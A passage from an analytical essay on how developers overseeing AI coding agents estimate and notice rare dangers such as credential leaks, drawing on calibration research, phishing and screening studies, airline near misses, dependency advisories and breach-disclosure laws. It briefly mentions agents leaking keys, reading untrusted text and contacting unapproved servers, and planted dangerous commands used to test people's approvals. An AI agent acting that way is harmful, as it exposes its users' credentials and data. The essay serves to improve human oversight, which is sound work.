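The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a 45-minute course that taught them to start from a reference class (a group of similar past events), average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The course helped modestly. Among people who worked alone in the first year, those who took it had an average score of 0.36 on forecasts from the middle of the period a question was open, compared with 0.40 for those with no training (lower is better). Working in a team helped more, since even untrained team members averaged 0.33.

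Training improved both calibration and resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The tournament ran for four years with new questions each year, and trained individuals scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones in every year. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when forecasters said they had compared the event with similar ones.

A developer who had learned this method would first ask how often agents leak secrets in similar projects. There seems to be no published rate, so the developer would have to guess the number the method starts from.

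The forecasters were also least reliable when they claimed to be certain. When they gave an outcome a 100% chance early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to forecasters not updating their predictions. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a developer's certainty that a command is safe, because a developer who approves thousands of commands needs to be right far more often than 99% of the time.

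One forecasting question was whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained individuals, who scored 1.31.

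Those scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. A single event can't show which was closer to the true probability, and forecasters who say 15% should expect to be surprised about one time in seven. Even in a tournament with almost 200 questions, the researchers could learn very little from one occurrence of an unlikely event about how well people judge its probability.

### A course for security staff

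Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen recommend calibration training for security staff in their book *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016). Hubbard's company sells a calibration course, in which trainees see the company's own figures on how much earlier groups improved. Kelly and Mandel tested the course independently on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*.

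The course takes three or four hours and includes six practice tests on general knowledge, with feedback after each. Trainees learn to check their confidence with an imaginary bet. Someone who says they are 80% sure of an answer can either win $1,000 if the answer is right or spin a wheel that gives them an 80% chance of winning $1,000. If they prefer the wheel, they are less than 80% sure, and they lower the figure until they have no preference. Trainees also assume that their answer is wrong and try to explain why.

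Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts before and after the course with questions about the populations of large cities. In one task, analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure. Before the course, far too few of the ranges contained it, and the analysts did much better afterwards. In the other task, they judged statements true or false and gave their confidence in each answer. They were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

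The researchers concluded that the course had mainly made people less confident, whether or not they had been overconfident. The study had no untrained comparison group, so taking a second test might account for some of the change. But a general loss of confidence explains why the course appeared to help with one task and harm the other.

Developers who trust their agents too much would benefit from being less confident, but a small change in confidence has a large effect when someone is nearly certain. A developer who goes from 99.99% to 99% sure that a session is safe has moved by less than one percentage point, but now thinks a leak is 100 times as likely. If a leak would cost $1 million, the expected loss rises from $100 to $10,000 a session, and the developer should stop using the agent. The imaginary wheel would not help decide which figure is right, because the slice for a 1 in 10,000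 chance would be only 0.036 degrees wide.

### Developers judging their own work

Developers get unusually clear feedback on their estimates of how long a task will take. Gruschke and Jørgensen asked five students and ten professionals to estimate programming tasks and say how uncertain each estimate was. The developers then did the tasks and saw how far off they had been. Most were overconfident at first.

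A randomised experiment with 20 professional developers in Norway tested whether reflection improves time estimates. Ten spent at least 30 minutes after each task working out what they could learn from their estimate, while the other ten did the same five tasks without the sessions. The sessions made no measurable difference. On the last four tasks, the median error was 50% of the actual time with the sessions and 49% without, and both groups remained overconfident. Errors shrank over time in both groups, so a company that had given everyone the sessions could easily have credited the sessions with the improvement.

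The developers who reflected wrote themselves sensible advice, such as to allow more time for testing, but their confidence hardly changed. One developer put the chance of finishing within 10% of the estimate at about 50% on each of the first three tasks, missed every time, and still lowered the figure little or not at all.

Outsiders were less overconfident than the original developers when given the same information. In a follow-up, 83 software professionals each saw one original developer's estimates and results, then judged how accurate that person's next estimates would be. On the final task, the original developers were 2.75 times as confident as they should have been that their estimates would be within 10% of the actual figure, compared with 1.7 times for the outsiders. The two groups were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, a team might get a more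 realistic view of its agent settings from someone on another project.

In the 2025 trial that Wu and colleagues cite, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a large error of a similar kind. As Willison described it, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers estimated afterwards that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. They knew how long each task took with or without AI, but could not see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

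The slowdown has probably ended. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they are probably too low because many developers withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. Models have also improved since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. That pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

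After finding a 40-point gap between what the developers believed and what it measured, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold gain in speed. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier gap and corrected for it, but they may also have corrected too far. If so, telling people about a measured bias can change their estimates, with the same risk of overcorrection that Kelly and Mandel found.

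### Why rare events are the hard case

The Brier score gives developers almost no reason to get very small probabilities right. If a developer says *p* and the true probability is *q*, the error adds an average of 2(*p* − *q*)² to the score on the tournament's scale. (Many people use a version of the score that counts only one of the two outcomes, which halves every figure.)

Suppose the developer says that the chance of a leak is 1% when it is really 0.01%. The average penalty for that error is 2 × 0.0099², or about 0.0002. The penalty for saying 60% when the truth is 50% is 0.02, a hundred times as much. A developer who always said that leaks were impossible would also score about 0.0002 on average if one session in 10,000 had a leak. That score would look nearly perfect next to the 0.07 that the tournament's best forecasters averaged in the final week of a question.

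Other scoring rules are stricter. A logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened, so it heavily penalizes people for calling an event nearly impossible when it then happens. The table compares the average penalties.

| Stated probability | True probability | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.009 |
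| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0002 | 0.036 |

The last row describes a developer who greatly underestimates the probability of leaks. The Brier score barely penalizes this error, and penalizes it no more than an overestimate by the same factor. The logarithmic score penalizes it nearly twice as much as the error in the first row, so it would suit training on leaks better. However, these penalties are averages that appear only over a long run of cases.

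If an agent session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, a developer would need 30,000 sessions to expect three leaks, and nobody can practise for that long. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's longer course involved 2,200 judgements. If each had concerned a 1 in 10,000 event, the chance of seeing even one during the course would have been about 20%.

Undetected leaks make things worse, because trainers need to know what happened to score estimates. If the team notices only one leak in 20, a developer who estimates a twentieth of the true rate would get the best score. This feedback would teach people who had judged the risk correctly to lower their estimates.

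A more promising approach would be to train developers on the more common steps that lead to a leak, which a log can record. For example, a developer could estimate how often the agent opens a file containing credentials, how often it then reads text from an untrusted source, and how often it then tries to contact an unapproved server. If the chances were 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, all three steps would occur in one session in 10,000.

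The developer could check the first estimate within weeks. The later ones would take longer to check. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three estimates were half the true figure, the combined estimate would be an eighth of the true one. This method also misses leaks that happen in other ways, such as when a poisoned dependency reads the credentials itself.

### Estimating danger and noticing it

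Better-calibrated estimates would not necessarily help developers catch dangerous commands. If one prompt in 60,000 is dangerous, a developer who gives every prompt a 1 in 60,000 chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated but may still approve them all. To stop the dangerous one, the developer needs resolution, which means noticing that this prompt differs from the others and understanding why the difference matters.

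Calibration and discrimination seem to improve with different training. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) gave some people feedback on their own performance and others feedback about the subject they were judging. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence, while learning about the subject helped more with discrimination, which is close to what Mellers and colleagues call resolution. For a developer, learning about the subject might include a lesson on how a harmless-looking script can send a file to an outside server.

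Good estimates matter most for decisions that developers make once and leave alone, such as whether to turn on a sandbox or keep live credentials on the machine. A developer who puts the chance of a leak at 1 in 10,000 will make different choices from one who puts it at 1 in 10 million. Attention matters more when a person has to answer each prompt. Calibration training is meant to improve estimates, and the tournament's lessons on reference classes may help with both estimates and attention. None of the training trials here involved coding agents, so any benefit to developers who supervise those agents is an inference.

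### Planting dangerous commands

If real dangers are too rare to provide practice, a trainer can supply artificial ones. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage and quickly tells screeners whether they spotted them.

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to counter the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss targets they rarely see. The one that worked was interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. People then kept searching well when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

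Wolfe's team concluded that rarity made people less willing to report a target, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Retraining restored that willingness. Similar training might make developers more willing to refuse doubtful commands, but they would probably refuse more harmless ones too. If refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3% to 6%, a session with 60 prompts would have about two more unnecessary interruptions.

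In its experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic safely planted dangerous commands to measure people's attention rather than train it. A training version would immediately show developers what they had approved and what the command would have done.

Planted commands could also distort developers' estimates. If one prompt in 100 is a test and one in 60,000 is a real danger, developers will see about 600 tests for every real one. They may think attacks are hundreds of times more common than they are, or that every suspicious command is a test. The trainer could avoid the first mistake by telling them the real rate, if anyone knew it. The second mistake is more dangerous, but it might be limited by requiring developers to refuse and report every suspicious command.

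The exercise can only teach people to spot what they can see, such as the disguised scripts in the scalex.dev game, so it would not help against poisoned packages. Developers who use auto mode also see few prompts to practise on.

### What happened with phishing

Companies already use a form of planted target when they train staff with fake phishing emails. In 2025, Ho and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this training at a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated attacks to more than 19,500 employees. Employees who fell for one saw training material, unless they were in the comparison group.

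On average, trained employees fell for later attacks only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Most people spent very little time on the training material. How recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course also had no significant link to how likely they were to fall for an attack.

These results are compatible with Wolfe's. His participants had concentrated practice with many targets, whereas the hospital employees received a fake attack about once every three and a half weeks, among all their other email. That is too infrequent to make attacks feel common. Wolfe's participants also only had to search, while the employees were trying to get through their inboxes, just as developers are usually trying to finish a piece of software.

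Training with a small effect could still be worth paying for. In the invented example where leaks cost an average of $100 a session, an hour of training that prevented 2% of them would save $2 a session. If that hour of the developer's time cost $60, the employer would recover the money after 30 sessions. But the expected loss would still be $98 a session, and the employer could probably reduce it much more by using the hour to take live credentials off the developer's machine instead.

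## Whether disclosing incidents helps

If companies and developers disclosed more of what goes wrong, others could learn from failures they haven't had or haven't noticed. Disclosure could tell developers the odds of a leak, or give them a case to remember when a prompt appears. It could also make a company face consequences for carelessness it would otherwise keep quiet about. Researchers have tested memorable cases and compulsory disclosure in other fields, with modest results. Nobody seems to publish the figures needed to tell developers the odds.

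### Why a list of incidents gives no odds

A list of incidents leaves out near misses. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of ground surveillance at four American airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near-collisions per 100,000 interactions |
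|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near-collisions and Memphis the fewest, but Memphis's rate was nearly four times Atlanta's. This comparison is easy to get wrong, and the article says near-collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, although by its own counts Atlanta's rate was 11% lower. The rates are also uncertain, since Memphis's five events in a month are compatible with a long-run rate from about 10 to 71 per 100,000.

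Public lists of incidents with coding agents count the incidents but not the sessions. An agent's maker could supply the number of sessions, but dividing one by the other still wouldn't give the odds of a leak, because people notice only some leaks and report only some of those. Suppose developers report 12 thefts of credentials in 2 million sessions, and half of those who notice a theft report it. Then developers noticed about 24 thefts, or 12 per million sessions, and the true rate is higher by however many went unnoticed.

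- They notice 50% of thefts: 12 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 48 thefts, or 0.24 per 10,000 sessions
- They notice 2% of thefts: 12 ÷ (0.5 × 0.02) = 1,200 thefts, or 6 per 10,000 sessions

The same 12 reports are consistent with incident rates that differ by a factor of 25. A company could narrow the range by staging leaks of fake data and counting how many its staff and monitoring tools catch.

Developers might well respond to a published incident rate, and could even overreact, as most people did when Redmiles and colleagues told them of a 1% risk. Or they could dismiss a warning of "1 in 10,000" as practically zero. The warning would have to match the developer's settings, because an average over all users would overstate the risk for someone with a strict sandbox and understate it for someone in bypass mode with live credentials.

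### Stories about other people

Most people learn about security from stories rather than statistics. In *Stories as Informal Lessons About Security*, Rader, Wash and Brooks (2012) surveyed 301 undergraduates about a security story they had heard from someone else. About 64% had heard it from family or friends, and only 34 students from a news organisation. The most common subject was a visible computer problem, such as freezing or slowing down, which came up in 95 stories. Theft came up in 75.

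In their presentation slides, Rader and colleagues reported that 94% of the students said the story had changed how they thought about security, and 52% said they had changed their behaviour. These figures probably overstate how often stories have such effects, because the researchers had asked each student to pick the story whose details they could most easily recall, and people tend to forget stories that made no difference to them.

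Stories that contained a lesson had more than double the odds of changing behaviour. But Rader and colleagues concluded that stories seem to help people react to a threat more than prepare for one, and often don't convey what to do. This is a serious limitation for leaks, because the best protection against credential theft is to take the credentials off the machine beforehand. After a deletion, a developer can still react by restoring a backup.

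In *Replication*, Pfeffer, Mai and colleagues (2022) repeated the survey with 299 people of more varied ages and education and confirmed many of the findings. Younger and more educated people were less likely to say that a story had changed their thinking. Many developers are both, so stories may affect them less than the original figures suggest.

In *Who Provides Phishing Training?*, Wash and Cooper measured what people did after reading a story about phishing. They sent four fake phishing emails to 1,945 university staff over six weeks in 2016. People who clicked on a link saw either advice or a true story about phishing, from either a named security expert or "a fellow MSU employee". A comparison group saw no training. The researchers counted how many of the 421 people who had clicked on one of the first three emails clicked again.

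| Training | People | Clicked again |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from an expert | 76 | 18% |
| None | 81 | 23% |
| Story from a fellow employee | 89 | 24% |
| Advice from a fellow employee | 87 | 25% |
| Story from an expert | 88 | 34% |

Wash and Cooper emphasise that stories worked better when they came from a colleague, and advice worked better when it came from an expert. However, chance would produce differences this large about one time in five, and even the colleague's story did no better than no training.

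Stories may be better suited to decisions that people make only once. Fennell and Wash (2019), in *Do Stories Help People Adopt Two-factor Authentication*, found that stories made people willing to turn on the extra login step, though the researchers could not work out why. A developer who turns on a sandbox after hearing about a stolen key can stay protected even after forgetting the story. But Fennell and Wash measured willingness, and people don't always do what they say they are willing to do.

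Developers' own experience seems to shape the precautions they want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of those who had interrupted an agent for using too much time or money wanted it to check in when it exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of those who hadn't. But when a leak goes undetected, nobody has that experience or a reason to want a new check. Hearing about other people's incidents may not substitute for that experience, since developers in the same survey who knew of incidents approved actions more freely, though the survey can't show why.

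### The near misses that airlines ignored

Airlines have more practice at learning from incidents than software companies do. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested how well airlines learn, using American data from 1990 to 2007. Its statistical model compares each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines should not distort the result.

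Airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or another airline's, and after near misses with an obvious danger. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of danger. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) says airlines took fires on board and ice on the wings seriously, but overlooked events such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary. According to The Enterprise, they also overlooked faulty cockpit displays and a crew member becoming incapacitated.

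On 5 March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 came in steeply and fast to a short runway at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had used this kind of approach before without trouble. Georgetown University's account of the accident calls this a clear example of the normalization of deviance.

Some of the events may have been overlooked for good reason. If faulty displays rarely lead to accidents, studying each one would do little to improve an airline's safety record. Still, the result suggests that collecting reports is not enough, and that people also have to recognise which ones matter.

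Developers who report only what alarms them will report a deletion, which everybody knows can end badly, but not an agent that opens a credentials file without needing to. A company that wants to learn about leaks would have to decide in advance that certain harmless-looking events count as incidents, such as an unexplained reading of credentials or a blocked connection to an unknown server.

Disclosing only visible failures could make matters worse by drawing effort away from larger risks. In the invented example where deletions cost an average of $5 a session and leaks $100, an hour of work on backups that halves the losses from deletions saves $2.50 a session. An hour on network restrictions that halves the losses from leaks saves $50. If true stories about deleted databases persuade a team to spend its one free hour on backups, it saves $47.50 less per session than it could have. A team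 with no backups, though, might lose more from deletions than the example assumes.

### Public warnings and private ones

Developers already have a disclosure system for security flaws in packages. When someone finds a flaw, a public advisory usually lists the affected versions and the one that fixes it. These flaws are normally honest mistakes by a package's authors, unlike the malicious code in a poisoned dependency, but the response to advisories shows how developers react to warnings about a danger they can't see.

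Developers have often responded slowly to disclosures. Kula, German and colleagues (2017), in *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?*, traced the packages used by 4,659 software projects. After an advisory about a package for uploading files, one flawed version kept 98% of its peak number of users and another kept 86%. The number of projects using a flawed networking package rose from 165 to 209 after its advisory. That package's replacement had a substantially different design, so switching would have taken a lot of work.

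The researchers then wrote to 64 projects that still used flawed versions. Sixteen replied, of which 11 had been unaware of the flaw and 11 updated after the message. The breakdown by flaw shows that at most nine of the unaware projects updated, so some of those that updated had already known. One developer complained that "there are so many security vulnerabilities that it's a full time job" to keep up.

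A direct message seems to have prompted several projects to act when a public advisory had not. Developers who received the message learned that their own project was affected, whereas readers of an advisory have to work that out themselves. The sample is tiny, though, and people who answer a stranger's message about security are probably more conscientious than those who don't.

Software can now send such messages automatically. GitHub's Dependabot, for example, checks a project's packages and proposes updates that the developer can accept with a click. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites a study of JavaScript projects whose developers accepted most of Dependabot's security updates within several days. They accepted fixes for severe flaws about as quickly as fixes for minor ones. An older study, cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot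 Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), found that projects with automated update requests updated 1.6 times as often as projects without notifications, though developers accepted only about a third of the requests.

A larger recent study suggests that most projects that fixed a known flaw did so by accident, during ordinary maintenance, rather than in response to its disclosure. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed 832 flaws in Java packages and found 1,677 cases in which a project had moved to a fixed version. In 85.3% of these cases, the move came after the flaw appeared in the US government's public catalogue, but only 7.0% of a sample of the linked update requests and discussions mentioned the flaw.

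Projects that had set Dependabot to propose routine version updates took a median of 10.4 days to adopt a fixed version, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Better-run projects may be more likely to set it up, so the tool may account for only part of the difference. Only 8.5% of the moves to a fixed version came from projects with this setting.

Installing every new package version within hours can be harmful, because a project may install a malicious one before anybody has examined it. Dependabot's "cooldown" setting makes it wait before it proposes a new version. Security firms reported the infected `tensorlake` release within about a day, so a project that waited a week would probably have avoided it. With a waiting period, disclosure protects developers who never read about the incident, as long as the registry withdraws the package before the period ends.

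### Laws that make companies tell their customers

Most evidence on mandatory disclosure comes from American breach notification laws, which require companies to tell people when someone may have obtained their personal data. California passed the first, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. Legislators hoped that customers would protect themselves once warned, and that companies would guard data better to avoid having to warn them.

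*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in identity theft in states that had just adopted a disclosure law with changes over the same period in states that had not. This comparison was possible because states adopted the laws at different times. The paper estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

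An earlier draft by Romanosky and colleagues used 800 observations, two a year for each of 50 states, and allowed for income, unemployment, other kinds of fraud and national trends. It estimated that the laws reduced thefts by 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When the researchers measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant. Stricter laws, such as those that let customers sue, worked no better than others.

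The complaints don't show which thefts began with a breach, so the draft's 5.7% drop covers all reported identity theft. If the laws affected only thefts that began with a breach, the percentage drop among those must have been larger.

- Breaches cause 35% of identity theft: 5.7 ÷ 35 = a 16% fall in thefts from breaches
- Breaches cause 12% of identity theft: 5.7 ÷ 12 = a 48% fall in thefts from breaches

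Surveys cited in the draft support both shares. A law that mainly requires companies to send letters is unlikely to have prevented nearly half of the thefts caused by breaches. Either breaches caused much more than 12% of identity theft, or the law's true effect was near the lower end of the confidence interval.

The study also can't show whether companies improved their security, because Romanosky and colleagues did not measure security spending. They cite earlier research in which companies appeared to invest more after the laws, but customers' own precautions could also explain a fall in theft. Many customers took no precautions, though. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered.

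A large company may easily bear the cost of disclosure. The retailer TJ Maxx reported that a breach involving over 47 million customer records cost it $178 million, or less than $4 a record. A year later its quarterly profits were up 47%. Another study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that disclosing a privacy breach lowered a company's share price by 0.6% on the day, and that the fall did not last.

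A duty to disclose also gives companies a reason not to look for leaks. Suppose each reported leak costs a company $500,000 in letters, lawyers and lost customers. If the company detects one leak in ten, disclosure adds an average of $50,000 to the cost of a leak. If it buys a logging system that detects half of them, disclosure adds an average of $250,000. The system might still be worth buying, since it lets the company stop a theft sooner, but the duty to disclose makes it less attractive. Legislators could offset this by requiring companies to keep logs or by penalising them less for leaks they find themselves.

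It would be hard to tell from the number of reports whether disclosure helps. After breach disclosure laws passed, companies began to report breaches they would previously have kept quiet, so Romanosky and colleagues did not judge the laws by the number of known breaches. A new duty to report thefts through coding agents would probably make such thefts seem to increase, even if it reduced them.

### Whether a stolen key would count

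The definitions in a disclosure law determine which failures it reveals. As Romanosky and colleagues describe the state laws of 2009, personal information generally meant a person's name together with another identifier, such as a driving licence number, and a breach generally meant that someone had acquired that information without permission. Those definitions would have covered only some of a coding agent's failures.

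- An agent sends a cloud access key to a stranger, who has not used it. The company would not have to tell anyone, because the key is not personal information.
- The stranger uses the key to copy customers' names and licence numbers. The company would have to tell the customers, if it found out.
- An agent deletes the customer database. The company would probably not have to tell anyone, because nobody acquired the data.

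These laws therefore bring more leaks than deletions to light, while news coverage of agents does the opposite. But they don't cover a stolen key before anyone has used it, when a warning would help most. In some states, a company also had to notify customers only if it thought harm was likely. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a later legal article arguing that such differences matter, as do whether regulators must be told and who can enforce the law.

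The letters would also teach other developers very little. Few of the letters told customers which data had been compromised, according to research that Romanosky and colleagues cite. Other developers would need to know the agent's permission settings, which customers have no use for.

Another difficulty with any duty to report AI incidents is that no single party may know enough to report a theft. The maker of the agent may never hear that a customer's key was stolen, and the customer may discover the theft without learning that an agent was involved. If the duty falls only on the maker, most thefts will go unreported unless customers have a reason to tell the maker about them. A duty that applies only to deaths, injuries or very large losses will not cover an ordinary key theft.

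### What a useful report would contain

A report that helps other developers judge their own risk needs more than a description of what went wrong. The table shows the main entries for such a report, with an invented theft as an example.

| Entry | Invented example | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at risk | 40,000 sessions with the same settings | How often such thefts happen, once combined with other reports |
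| Access granted | Bypass mode, a live cloud key and no network restrictions | Whether the reader's own settings are similar |
| Time to discovery | 74 days, through an unexpected cloud bill | How long a theft can stay hidden, and what reveals it |
| Loss | $180,000, including staff time | How bad such a theft can be |
| Who bore it | The company $60,000, its customers $120,000 | Whether the people who chose the settings paid for the result |

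One such report gives a poor estimate of the odds. A single theft in 40,000 sessions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 1.6 million. The company is also in the data only because it had a theft. If 50 similar companies had each run 40,000 sessions and found none, the combined rate would be one detected theft in about 2 million sessions. Estimating the rate would therefore also require session counts for companies with nothing to report, either from the companies themselves or from the agent's maker.

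Knowing how long thefts usually take to discover helps correct recent counts, which omit thefts not yet found. Suppose companies have reported 20 thefts that happened between January and March, and that in earlier years only 40% of the thefts they eventually found were found this quickly. They can expect to find about 50 in the end (20 ÷ 0.4). This correction doesn't cover thefts that nobody ever finds. Staged leaks are a better guide to those.

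Anyone whose key or data was stolen needs a direct message at once. The package registry and the agent's maker need the technical details to block the same attack elsewhere, and the public report can wait until they have blocked it. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, 17.9% of flaws became public before a fixed version existed, and projects then waited between a few days and more than four months for one. The public report can also leave out the name of the developer who approved the command, since naming that person would mainly discourage others from speaking up.

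Companies could also publish the share of their agent sessions that run with live credentials and unrestricted network access. An auditor could check this figure even if nobody had noticed a theft, just as an inspector can see a dirty kitchen before anyone is ill. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which restaurants became cleaner, and fewer people fell ill from their food, after they had to display their hygiene scores. The figure for agent sessions would let customers compare companies, though it would not give the odds of a theft. A company could not improve its figure by failing to look for leaks.
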